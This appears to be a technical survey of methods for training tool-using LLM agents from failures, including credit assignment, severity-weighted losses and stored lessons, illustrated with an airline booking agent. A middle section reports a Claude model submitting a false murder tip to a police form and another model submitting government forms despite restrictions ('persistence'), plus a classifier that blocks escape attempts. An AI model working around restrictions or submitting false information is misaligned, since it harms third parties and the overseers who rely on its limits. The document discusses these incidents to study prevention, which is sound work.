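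This happened largely because failed attempts were longer, and training averaged over all tokens, which gave longer attempts more influence. Suppose the successful attempts in the example have 100 tokens per step, including reasoning, and the failed one has 150. Averaged over all 1,300 tokens, the tool credit is −0.075. With equal weight for each attempt, it would be +0.027. When the researchers used equal weights to recalculate the credit from their run, it was negative in only 8.2% of batches. Equal weighting might therefore prevent most of the net penalty, but the paper doesn't report training a model that way.

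Retries make failed attempts longer. When its first call failed, the trained model made another call in the next step 89.4% of the time, compared with 11.9% when the first call succeeded. If the attempt still fails, training penalises every retry, including those that worked. In the lost booking, it would penalise step 3, where the agent noticed the swapped airports and searched again.

*ReGRPO* (2026) instead trains the agent directly to recover from errors. It changes a successful tool call to make it slightly wrong, runs it to get a real error, and has a stronger model explain what went wrong and how to fix it. Training can then reward the agent for diagnosing the error and making a better call.

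The formula for tool credit is sound, but the evidence that negative credit caused the decline is weaker. The share of attempts with a tool call rose slightly, though a net penalty on calls might have reduced it. The penalties may have shifted probability from working code to similar code that doesn't run. Causation could also run the other way, because worse code leads to more retries, which make failed attempts longer and the credit more negative. The decline and the negative credit probably reinforce each other.

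### Three corrections

The paper's remedy, *Transition-Aware Credit Assignment* (TACA), makes three changes to training.

The first, *Advantage Projection*, applies when the average advantage of the tool tokens is negative. It raises every tool token's advantage by the same amount, so that the average becomes zero. In the example the average is −98/220, or −0.45. Adding 0.45 changes the successful attempts' tool tokens from +1.22 to +1.67 and the failed attempt's from −0.82 to −0.37, so the gap between them stays at 2.04.

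*Decision Contrast* compares attempts that used a tool with attempts that answered directly:

U = n/(n + η) · (mean reward with tools − mean reward without)

where n is the size of the smaller group and η reduces the correction when that group is small. Suppose three of five attempts with a tool succeed and one of three without it does. The difference is 0.27, and with η = 1 the correction is 0.2. Training then favours the marker that opens a tool call over the one that opens an answer. If direct answers had done better, it would do the reverse.

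*Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. This gives the model examples of working calls even when recent attempts contain few.

TACA beat multi-step GRPO in every comparison:

| Model and task | Multi-step GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 42.6% | 46.0% |
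| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 42.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 56.8% | 67.2% |

The WebShop result is the most relevant to an airline, because the agent has to search, choose and buy. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same state, reached 65.0% on WebShop, so much of the gain is available without TACA. More than half of the average programming gain comes from one of four problem sources, where the score rose from exactly 25% to exactly 50%.

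Removing any one of the three changes lowered the smallest Qwen model's mathematics average by 2.7 to 3.0 points. But the researchers didn't test Advantage Projection alone, so it is unclear how much negative tool credit contributed to the original problem. They also don't show that TACA prevents the decline in the run where they found it.

Advantage Projection could penalize an airline's agent too little. If the failed attempt in the example contained the cancellation, the correction would cut the penalty for cancelling by more than half. A developer with an expert flag on that step could exclude it from the correction, much as masking excludes bad steps from fine-tuning. Decision Contrast would rarely have any effect, because an airline's agent uses tools in nearly every conversation, so there would usually be no direct answers to compare.

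### When the format of tool calls breaks down

An earlier study found a more sudden failure and explained it differently. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on 300 multi-step tool tasks. The models got a reward only when they completed the whole task. One model's average score fell from 3.5% to zero, and the other's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

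Models use *control tokens* to mark where a tool call begins and where a message ends. As training continued, these markers began to appear inside ordinary sentences. Eventually one model mostly wrote the marker that opens a call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the message. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had made the control tokens far too likely.

The collapsed 1.5B model seems to have kept some of its ability to use tools. On another benchmark, it scored zero when it had to use the call format from its training, but 24.75% with an unfamiliar format, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. Neither model could complete the multi-step tasks in the unfamiliar format, so this evidence comes from simpler tasks.

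The two explanations are compatible, since negative tool credit concerns the direction in which training pushes tool calls and Hao and colleagues describe where the probability ended up. A net penalty on the contents of calls could contribute to the breakdown by shifting probability to other tokens, including the marker that ends the message.

This explanation must be incomplete, because a net penalty should also make the marker that opens a call less likely, and that marker became more common. Rare successes might explain the difference. If one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO gives every token in the successful attempt, including the control tokens, an advantage of +2.65. Neither study tested this, but a developer could do so by adding up the advantages separately for the control tokens and for the contents of calls.

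Imitating correct calls helped in both studies. Hao and colleagues alternated GRPO with fine-tuning on correct solutions to tasks where every attempt had failed. This raised the two models' average scores to 20.0% and 23.25%. But the 1.5B model's score in the unfamiliar format dropped to 8.75%, so it had become more dependent on one way of writing calls.

A drop in tool use doesn't always mean training has damaged the model. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that answered questions about images went from using its tool in about 20% of attempts to about 2%, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. The paper argues that GRPO's treatment of length can't fully explain the drop in tool use. The agent may have learned to answer without the tool, but an airline's agent needs tools to change a customer's booking.

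### Finding where two attempts diverge

If at least one attempt at a task succeeds, a developer can use it to find where a failed one went wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, do this for agents that use websites. Their software looks for a step in each attempt where the agent was in nearly the same situation but acted differently, and scores each such pair of steps:

score = 0.50 · state + 0.25 · action + 0.25 · failure

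Here *state* measures how similar the situations were, based on the page, the agent's memory and its progress. *Action* measures how meaningfully the next actions differed. *Failure* measures how well the surrounding steps fit a language model's diagnosis of what went wrong. The search works backwards from the end and keeps the highest-scoring pair that passes several quality checks. In one pair, both attempts had reached the sign-in panel of a job site, where the successful agent clicked to sign in and the other scrolled away.

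For the lost booking, this search would probably pick step 5, because the situations no longer match once the booking is gone. It would ignore the swapped airports at step 2, because it discards pairs that differ only in a search.

Liu and colleagues use the failed attempt only to find the step. In training, the agent sees the situation from the successful attempt and proposes eight actions. Software scores each from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches the successful action, and GRPO compares the scores. If none is good enough, or all score about the same, the agent imitates the correct action instead, so it can learn even when all eight proposals are wrong.

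The researchers compared training on about 4,500 critical steps with training on the full set of steps, using a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 82.7% | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on all steps | 84.4% | 60.8% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on critical steps | 86.4% | 66.4% | 57.7% |

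This is fairly good evidence that concentrating training on a few decisions helps. The improvement came mainly from making correct actions more likely. Their average log-probability rose from −0.59 to −0.37, while that of the wrong actions barely changed (−0.36 to −0.41). The failures were mostly useful for choosing what the agent should practise.

The paper doesn't report how often the chosen step matched a human's choice. The scoring also marks down valid actions that differ from those in the successful attempt. To use this method, an airline would need a successful attempt at the same task, which it could get from repeated simulations but rarely from a single conversation with a customer.

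### Partial rewards for near misses

Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, give failed attempts some reward when they resemble successful ones. Their method, GTPO, trains a model to solve mathematics problems by writing code. A failed attempt's reward is

r = 0.5 · (average similarity of its code to the code in successful attempts)

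A failure can therefore earn at most half as much as a success. If no attempt at the problem succeeded, it earns nothing.

GTPO also gives each step its own reward. A step with a formatting error loses 0.1, and the final reward counts for 10% less with each step back from the end. In a successful attempt with three steps and no errors, the steps get 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The discount depends on a step's position, not its contribution, so it doesn't identify the mistake.

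On five mathematics tests, GTPO averaged 51.3%, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. In a smaller comparison on two of the tests, adding the partial rewards raised the average from 45.3% to 46.9%. But separate rewards for each step reached 46.2% without the discount or partial rewards, so those two additions together gained only 0.7 points. The attempts had at most three steps, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks.

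Similarity to a success is a poor basis for rewarding a failure that does harm. The lost booking shares most of its tool calls with a successful attempt, so its similarity might be 0.9, which earns a reward of 0.45. Suppose two of the other seven attempts succeed, and the other five immediately transfer the customer to staff and earn 0.2 each. The mean reward is then 0.43. Leaving aside the discount, the lost booking gets an advantage of +0.06 and each harmless transfer gets −0.68, so training would make the agent slightly more likely to cancel the customer's flights.

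## Should worse failures count for more?

In the last example, the lost booking earned a partial reward because the method measured its similarity to a success and ignored the harm. An airline that wants to limit harm should look at the expected cost of its agent's failures, not only their number:

expected cost = Σ p(y) · c(y)

where p(y) is the probability of outcome y and c(y) is the harm it does. Suppose one agent misquotes a baggage fee in 5% of conversations, at a cost of $40 each time, and another loses a booking in 1%, at a cost of $600. The agent that loses bookings fails a fifth as often but costs three times as much per conversation ($6 against $2).

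To make training follow expected cost, a developer can weight the loss on each failed attempt:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the penalty for failure i and the weight wᵢ is its cost cᵢ. In KTO, for example, the single weight λ_U on bad attempts would become a separate weight for each one. The weight leaves out the probability because common failures already appear more often in the data. If people notice only a share dᵢ of some kind of failure, its weight should be cᵢ/dᵢ.

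The argument for giving worse failures more weight is hard to dispute, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on an LLM agent. The closest experiments either use weights that measure something other than harm or study a robot.

### A task can succeed and still do harm

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On one page about an unsolved murder, the model found a police form and wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description.

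The tip ended up in the spam records and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it more than two months later and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

A verifier that checked only whether the form went through would have passed this attempt. In another case, a model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website, but it submitted them. Anthropic calls most of the incidents "persistence", meaning that a model couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Training that rewards only completion would reinforce this behavior.

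A developer therefore needs one label for whether the agent did what the user asked and another for harm. The booking correction could end in any of these ways:

| What the agent does | Did what she asked? | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the return flight with her consent | Yes | None |
| Cancels without asking, then rebooks at the old fare | Yes | None this time, but it put both flights at risk |
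| Transfers her to staff | No | A short delay |
| Cancels and cannot rebook at the old fare | No | High |

Both the false tip and the lucky rebooking did little harm, but the expected harm of such actions is much higher. Suppose a spam filter catches 95% of false tips, and one that reaches detectives does 100 units of harm. Each false tip then has an expected harm of 5 units. If labellers recorded only the harm that occurred, they would score 19 in 20 of these tips as zero, and a small collection might contain none with a higher score.

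Reporter.gr quotes a similar warning from Anthropic in *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. The company said that the incidents had limited impact, but that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more capable. For a lost booking, a specialist could estimate how much fares usually rise in the weeks after a purchase, instead of using the fare this customer happened to face.

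### A thousand failures

Suppose an airline has 1,000 labelled failures. Minor ones cost 1 each, serious ones 10, and the worst 100:

| Class | Failures | Share of influence without weights | Share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | 90% | 32% |
| Serious | 90 | 9% | 32% |
| Worst | 10 | 1% | 36% |

The weights do what the airline wants, but training now depends heavily on ten conversations. A standard measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

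n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If the failures are independent and equally noisy, a weighted average of them is as noisy as a plain average of n_eff failures, where n_eff is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here n_eff is 2,800² / 109,900, or about 71. If two or three of the ten worst cases involve the same unusual fare rule, the agent may learn more about that rule than about cancelling bookings.

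Heavy weights also magnify labelling errors. Suppose the experts wrongly put nine of the 900 minor failures in the worst class, an error rate of 1%. That class then has 19 members, ten real and nine false, and the false ones supply about 47% of its weight and 24% of the weight in the whole collection. Labelling the worst failures as minor does less damage at the same error rate, because there are only ten of them.

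The top class is small enough to check. At 20 minutes each, a second specialist could review all 19 failures in just over six hours. Annotators often disagree on harder cases, so an airline should probably do this before giving any failure 100 times the usual weight.

### Reward or multiplier?

In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward or multiply the advantage by a weight. The choice matters in GRPO because dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove the difference between a small penalty and a large one. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 whether its reward is −1 or −1,000.

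When a group contains several kinds of outcome, a very large penalty causes a different problem. Suppose two attempts change the flight correctly (reward 1), five transfer the customer to staff (reward 0) and one loses the booking. The advantages depend on the penalty for the lost booking:

| Outcome | Advantage if a lost booking gets −1 | Advantage if it gets −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct change | +1.46 | +0.40 |
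| Transfer to staff | −0.21 | +0.37 |
| Lost booking | −1.88 | −2.65 |

With the larger penalty, training rewards a transfer almost as much as a correct change. Calculating the advantages first and then multiplying them by the severity weights avoids this. With ordinary rewards of 1 and 0, a weight of 4 would change only the lost booking's advantage, from −0.58 to −2.31.

But a multiplier does nothing when every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. Giving worse failures a lower reward still helps in that case. If five attempts lose the booking and three transfer the customer, each transfer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each lost booking gets −0.77, so the agent at least learns to fail less harmfully.

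An experiment by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, shows how badly a large penalty can turn out. They trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. They used GiGPO, which adds a comparison of actions taken in the same situation to GRPO. A success normally earned 10 and a failure 0. In one version, the researchers gave failures −10 instead:

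| Reward for a failure | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success on unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 84.8% |
| −10 | 50.5% | 39.4% |

Plain GRPO reached 72.8% and 70.1%, so the penalty more than cancelled the benefit of comparing individual actions. Every failure got the same −10 penalty, regardless of severity. The result is therefore a reason to be careful when changing rewards, but it doesn't test severity weights.

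The formulas suggest an explanation that the paper doesn't test. For whole attempts, rewards of 10 and −10 produce the same advantages as 10 and 0. But when individual actions are compared, the final reward shrinks by 5% for each step back from the end. With a failure reward of 0, every step in a failed attempt is worth 0. With −10, an action five steps before the end is worth −7.7, while the same action in the same situation 45 steps before the end is worth −1.0. Training may therefore have penalized actions for coming late in an attempt rather than for being wrong.

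Zheng and colleagues got better results by leaving the reward at 0 and crediting an action when it led to a situation from which other attempts often succeeded. This raised success to 93.0% on familiar tasks and 88.7% on unfamiliar ones.

### Weights for repairable errors and important requirements

*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing severity weights on tool-using agents. Its weights measure how clearly the record shows what went wrong and how easily the agent could repair it. Software labels each turn of a conversation using fixed rules. A tool call in a turn that needed none starts with a weight of 2.0, a missing call with 1.5, and a call that leaves the database in the wrong state with 1.0. A failure type's weight rises when the failure is common and rarely appears in successful attempts. *SEAL* multiplies each attempt's GRPO advantage by the average weight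 of its turns, which stays between 0.5 and 2.0.

These weights can be higher for less severe mistakes. The turn in which the agent cancelled the booking would start at 1.0, while a harmless but unnecessary lookup would start at 2.0.

SEAL also adds hints during training, such as advice to find a missing airport code before trying a search again. Hu and colleagues tested the weights and the hints separately with a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 tool-use tasks:

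| Hints during training | Equal weights | Weights based on the type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.75% | 35.50% |
| Adapted to recent failures | 34.50% | 40.25% |

With fixed hints, the weights added 0.75 points, which is three tasks. Weights and adapted hints together added 5.5 points over having neither, possibly because the hints turn some all-failure groups into groups with a few successes, where the weights can have an effect. But the researchers trained each version only once, so the apparent interaction could partly be luck. The experiment still suggests that weights within a narrow range are fairly safe, since neither weighted version did worse than its unweighted counterpart.

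Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, trained models to answer medical questions, using weights that measure how important each requirement of a good answer is. The four classes are "nice to have", "should have", "must have" and "contraindication", with starting weights of 4, 5, 6 and 8. After each stage of training, requirements that the model misses more often than average gain weight:

w = ω · exp(τ), where τ increases by 0.1 · (error rate − average error rate)

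and ω is the starting weight. If the model misses a group of requirements 30 percentage points more often than average, their weight rises by about 3%. No weight can rise or fall by more than a factor of 1.2. That limit alone would allow a "should have" to reach 6 while a "must have" fell to 5, so another rule keeps the classes in order.

An airline could use the same two limits. If its agent often misquoted baggage fees and rarely lost a booking, the weight on fee errors could grow but never exceed the weight on lost bookings.

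Freezing the requirements' weights and wording lowered the score by 3.17 points on a set of difficult health conversations and by 4.40 points on questions about dental X-rays. This is evidence for adapting the requirements during training. It doesn't show that severity classes are better than equal weights, because the frozen version kept the classes too. Each result comes from a single training run.

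Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a model judge had credited with meeting a requirement and deleted the text that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. If developers used a similar judge to assign severity, it might credit an airline's agent with asking for consent when the agent hadn't, and so miss some of the most serious failures.

### Evidence from robotics

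Robotics researchers have tested weights based on harm more directly, but on systems that predict failures instead of acting. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) trained classifiers to warn that a simulated robot would get into trouble within about five seconds. The penalty was 1 for straying from the path, 5 for a near miss and 25 for a collision. Each training example's weight was 1 plus twice its penalty, so a near miss counted 11 times as much as normal driving.

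Weighting raised the share of severe events that the simplest classifier caught from 85.1% to 98.5%, but false alarms also rose, from 14.3% to 33.3% of normal cases. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks failures above normal cases, fell slightly from 0.943 to 0.934. The weighted classifier therefore raised more alarms but was no better at telling failures from normal driving. Lowering the alarm threshold without weighting caught 91.8% of severe events, with 23.7% false alarms.

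A more elaborate version also gave extra weight to events that happened near obstacles or when the sensors were unreliable. It caught 99.8% of severe events but raised a false alarm in half of normal cases. When Ferzana set both weighted classifiers to the same false alarm rate, the elaborate one caught 98.6% and the simpler one 98.4%, so almost all of the elaborate version's advantage had come from a threshold that triggered more alarms.

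The main simulation had no collisions, so Ferzana ran another with a less careful robot. Weighting by cost raised the share of collisions caught from 85.0% to 96.6%, but it also raised false alarms from 23.5% to 41.3%. These results suggest that an airline should compare severity weights with a simpler alternative, such as making the agent ask for confirmation more often.

Two other robotics studies give extra weight to moments when a person took over from the robot. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) used a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. All its weighted versions gave the human's corrections a weight of 9. The control gave every other moment a weight of 1, while two others used a learned critic to reduce the weight of moments when the robot was failing or making little progress.

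The control completed 14 of 20 sandwiches and each critic-weighted version completed 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Badly failed subtasks, in which the robot missed or damaged an ingredient, fell from seven to two out of 120. But the weights measured correction and progress, and the experiment didn't test whether 9 was a good weight for the corrections.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a person take over a simulated robot around the point where it began to fail. They then trained the robot's policy on 2,320 successful rescues. When restarted from new failures, the robot recovered in 51.9% of attempts, compared with 22.5% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. Recovery rose to 53.5% when they added failed attempts and used a critic to weight the actions, with weights capped at 100, but this difference was within the margin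 of error.

The critic gave actions from around the failures an average weight of 5.63 and actions from the human rescues only 1.54. Since training imitated the highly weighted actions more often, this was the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The rescues still supplied 94.7% of the training examples because there were so many more of them.

Concentrating on rescues also made the policy worse from a normal starting position, where its success rate fell from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because it had learned the human's slower movements and ran out of time. When half of the training examples came from ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded 27.5% of the time from normal starts and recovered from 45.3% of failures. An airline that gave most of the weight to a few disasters could similarly end up with an agent that is worse at handling ordinary changes, so it should test ordinary changes separately.

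### More examples instead of more weight

If the airline can reproduce its worst failures in a simulator, it can train on more than ten conversations of that kind. If it collects 100 different examples and gives each a weight of 10, the class still has 36% of the influence, but the effective sample size rises from 71 to 394.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, do something similar for robots. Their "criticality" is the predicted risk of failure, not the harm a failure would cause. They use it to choose which situations to collect, then resample the data so that risky situations appear about as often as they did originally. This helps them find rare examples without permanently changing how much those examples count in training.

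He and colleagues also tested whether variety helps, using a simple classification problem with ten kinds of exception to a general rule. One training set repeated a single kind of exception, and another covered all ten. On the nine kinds missing from the narrower set, accuracy was 45.4% with that set and 77.2% with the broader one. But the broader set had room for fewer ordinary examples, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92.4% to 70.8%. For robots, they therefore keep the original policy and switch to the specially trained one only when the predicted risk is high.

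### Who sets the scale?

Specialists can rank failures more easily than they can put numbers on them. Most would agree that a lost booking is worse than a misquoted fee, but training also requires a number for how much worse, such as ten or 100 times. A developer could ask how many customers would have to be misquoted a $40 fee before the total harm matched one lost booking. Several specialists should answer separately, and the airline should try training with the lowest and highest reasonable answers. In Ferzana's main simulation, 96.0% of severe events were still caught with a much flatter scale of 1, 2 and 5, so the exact numbers may matter less than a sensible order.

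The people who bear the harm should also have a say in how much a failure counts. If the airline counted only its own losses, it might see selling the customer a new ticket at twice the price as a gain. The false tip could have harmed police officers and a victim's family, but they weren't using the model, so their dissatisfaction would never appear in its ratings.

Even with a good scale, a developer may want to compress it before training. For the 1,000 failures above, these are some of the options:

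| Weights for minor, serious and worst failures | Influence of the worst ten | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4% | 883 |
| 1, 3.2, 10 | 8% | 589 |
| 1, 10, 30 | 14% | 233 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 36% | 71 |

The weights 1, 2 and 4 span the same range as SEAL's limits. The weights 1, 3.2 and 10, which are the square roots of the costs, seem a reasonable starting point. They would give the worst failures eight times their unweighted influence and reduce the nine false flags' share of the total weight from 24% to 7%.

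The airline should still judge the trained agent by the full costs, alongside a separate count of failures in each class. The total cost alone can be misleading, because a month with six of the worst failures instead of ten would reduce it by 14%, and that could easily happen by chance.

### When a rule works better

A severity weight can make a harmful action rarer but can't guarantee that it never happens. If the agent handles 100,000 booking changes a year and training cuts wrongful cancellations to one in 1,000, it will still wrongly cancel 100 bookings a year. A check inside `cancel_reservation` could stop most of these cancellations. The software can look up most of the conditions in the airline's policy, but a person may have to judge whether the customer's insurance covers her reason for cancelling.

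Rules are most useful when software can test their conditions, the harm is hard to undo and legitimate exceptions are rare. They also suit failures with too few examples to learn from, such as the 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage that Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions. A permission check could have prevented most of those episodes.

Expected cost also indicates when the agent should ask first. If an action has a probability p of being wrong, a mistake costs H and a confirmation costs a, then asking is worthwhile when

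p · H > a

assuming that the person would catch the mistake. With H = 100 and a = 1, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. For a misquoted fee with H = 2, it should ask only above 50%.

A rule in the agent's instructions is weaker than one in the software. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. The instructions didn't expressly forbid submitting forms, so the model had to judge whether a false tip was destructive. Blocking every form would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped many harmless tasks.

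Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate classifier that checks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access, without relying on the agent's own judgement. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

Blocked actions are useful for training too. If the airline's software refuses a cancellation, the customer keeps her flights and the log shows no harm. The label should still reflect how severe the cancellation would have been if it had gone through. Otherwise the attempt will count as a minor failure in training, and the agent will keep relying on the software to block its mistakes.

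## Can an agent learn from failures without retraining?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, store a lesson from each failure as text, and show it to the agent during later tasks. Stored lessons have helped agents in most tests, though the tests mainly involved simulated homes, shops and phone apps. A lesson can also do harm, especially when it is wrong or the agent sees it at the wrong time.

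The approach goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent turns a score or a pass/fail verdict into a written summary of what went wrong and reads it before its next attempt. *Reflexion* reports gains of 22 percentage points on ALFWorld's household tasks after 12 rounds, 20% on reasoning questions and up to 11% on programming tasks. These agents could retry a task they had failed. An airline can't retry the task for a customer whose booking is gone, so the lessons have to help the next customer.

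### From a lost booking to a lesson

For the lost booking, the procedure might look like this:

1. **Diagnose the failure.** The agent cancelled at step 5 because it assumed that a new date needs a new booking.
2. **Write a rule.** "To change one flight, call `update_reservation_flights` and keep the other flights as they are. Cancel only if the policy allows it and the customer has agreed."
3. **Store the rule with its source.** The entry links to the full record and notes that the attempt failed.
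4. **Retrieve it.** When another customer wants to change a flight, software finds the rule by comparing her request with earlier ones.
5. **Apply it.** The software adds the rule to the agent's instructions, and the agent decides whether it fits.

The diagnosis is often a guess. A model told only that the attempt failed might attribute the failure to the higher fare and write a rule about checking prices before cancelling, which would leave the real mistake uncorrected. *Memory as Belief* (2026) therefore allows the model to record a pitfall or a check, but not to recommend an answer, if every attempt at a task failed.

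Successes can also lead to bad lessons. If an agent cancels a booking and happens to rebook at the old fare, the writer might recommend cancelling. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether lessons drawn from chance results affect later decisions. In one version of its instructions, the writer must judge a decision only by what the agent could have known beforehand.

### Raw records or rules?

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared several ways of presenting past runs. Three models went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks each in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, and then attempted new tasks. These are the average success rates:

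| What the agent could use | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Stored rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Stored rules and raw records | 49.3% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with new guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Stored rules helped agents, but less than the records the rules came from. The paper's title is a little misleading, because agents with stored rules did worse than agents with no memory in only one of 18 comparisons.

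In the best design, a model read the old records, wrote guidance for the current task and discarded it afterwards. The guidance could be a pattern to imitate or a broader plan, both drawn from successes, or a list of things to avoid, drawn from up to five failures with one success for contrast. Software chose among these forms, or supplied the records themselves, based on what had worked on similar tasks.

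The researchers also tested one of the models with a single form of guidance for every task. Plans worked best on ALFWorld and imitation worked best on WebShop, so avoidance rules were not the best on either. When the software chose the form for each task, it used avoidance rules for 14% to 29% of tasks, partly because it had to try every form early on.

When the researchers stored the guidance for reuse instead of discarding it, success fell in all four settings they tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. They suggest that errors in stored guidance can lead to more of the same errors. Suppose a stored rule recommends cancelling and rebooking. The agent follows it, some of those attempts happen to succeed, and a model that reads the new records writes another rule recommending the same thing. Deleting the original rule would not remove the records or the second rule.

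The evidence for this cycle is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents' success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged. But a correct rule would also be flagged if agents retrieved it mainly for hard tasks.

The researchers tested wrong rules directly on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The agent succeeded on 40% of tasks with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong rules therefore led to only about one more failure than having no rules. That small difference is less reassuring for an airline, because the test counted failures and didn't measure the harm they did.

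### When lessons stop the agent from acting

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a WebShop agent whose instructions always included rules for recovering from failures. The rules came from ACE, a method that maintains a growing playbook of advice. The agent found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. Advice such as broadening a search helps when earlier searches have found nothing, but an agent that always has this advice in its instructions must keep judging whether it applies.

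This seems to be a general problem with ACE's playbook. Removing the lessons about failures raised the average reward on new WebShop tasks from 0.335 to 0.391, where 1 is a perfect purchase.

Sentry keeps its playbook of lessons separate from the agent's instructions. A monitor checks the agent's last five steps for loops, stalls and unsupported claims. When it finds one, it gives the agent up to five lessons about that kind of failure. It then checks the next ten steps, without access to the reward, and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovered.

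To test the timing, Ji and colleagues froze one playbook and varied when the agent saw it. They used WebShop and Mind2Web Replay, a set of recorded website tasks scored by the share of steps completed:

| Setup | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Monitor without a playbook | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Monitor, with lessons shown only after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
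| The same, with the whole playbook also always in view | 0.296 | 0.599 |

This is fairly good evidence that the timing of a lesson matters, because the lessons were identical. But the longer instructions could explain part of the drop, and the comparison used a single model with 9 billion parameters. The comparison also didn't test putting the lessons only in the instructions, since the last version still showed them after failures.

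Getting an agent to act is not always an improvement. In another test with 100 WebShop tasks, the agent bought something in 23 tasks without Sentry but fully succeeded in only 6. With Sentry, it bought something in 79 and fully succeeded in only 14. WebShop gives partial credit for an imperfect purchase, but an airline customer with the wrong ticket may be worse off than one who is still waiting.

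Showing lessons only after a failure would also be too late to prevent the lost booking. When an action is valid, Sentry's advice applies to the agent's next step, and by then the agent would already have cancelled the reservation. A developer could instead show the lesson whenever the agent is about to call `cancel_reservation`.

### Letting the agent check a lesson

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that lets the agent look up where a lesson came from. Each lesson links to a short diagnosis of the decisions that made a run succeed or fail, and to the full record of that run. The agent is instructed to open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

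In one example from PlanCraft, a benchmark about crafting items in Minecraft, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that works. An agent with only the lessons followed it and failed, while an agent that also had links to the run records opened one from a successful run, saw the procedure work and completed the task. A rule like "never cancel a reservation" could cause the same problem for an airline, because it would block legitimate cancellations.

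Lee and colleagues tested the links on eight sets of tasks:

| Measure | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all eight sets | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Score on retail customer service | 86.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| Failures on tasks the agent usually solves without memory | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The last row covers tasks that the agent solved in most of three earlier runs without memory. The links reduced failures on these tasks from 6.5% to 4.5%. But the agent failed 9.7% of them when run again without memory, so many of these failures could be ordinary variation between runs. A language model judge reviewed failures on tasks the agent had always solved without memory. It attributed 26 failures without the links, and 13 with them, to wrong or misapplied lessons.

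The results are less encouraging on the retail tasks, which are the closest to an airline's work. Lessons alone did slightly worse than no memory, and the 1.4-point gain with links is smaller than the variation between runs.

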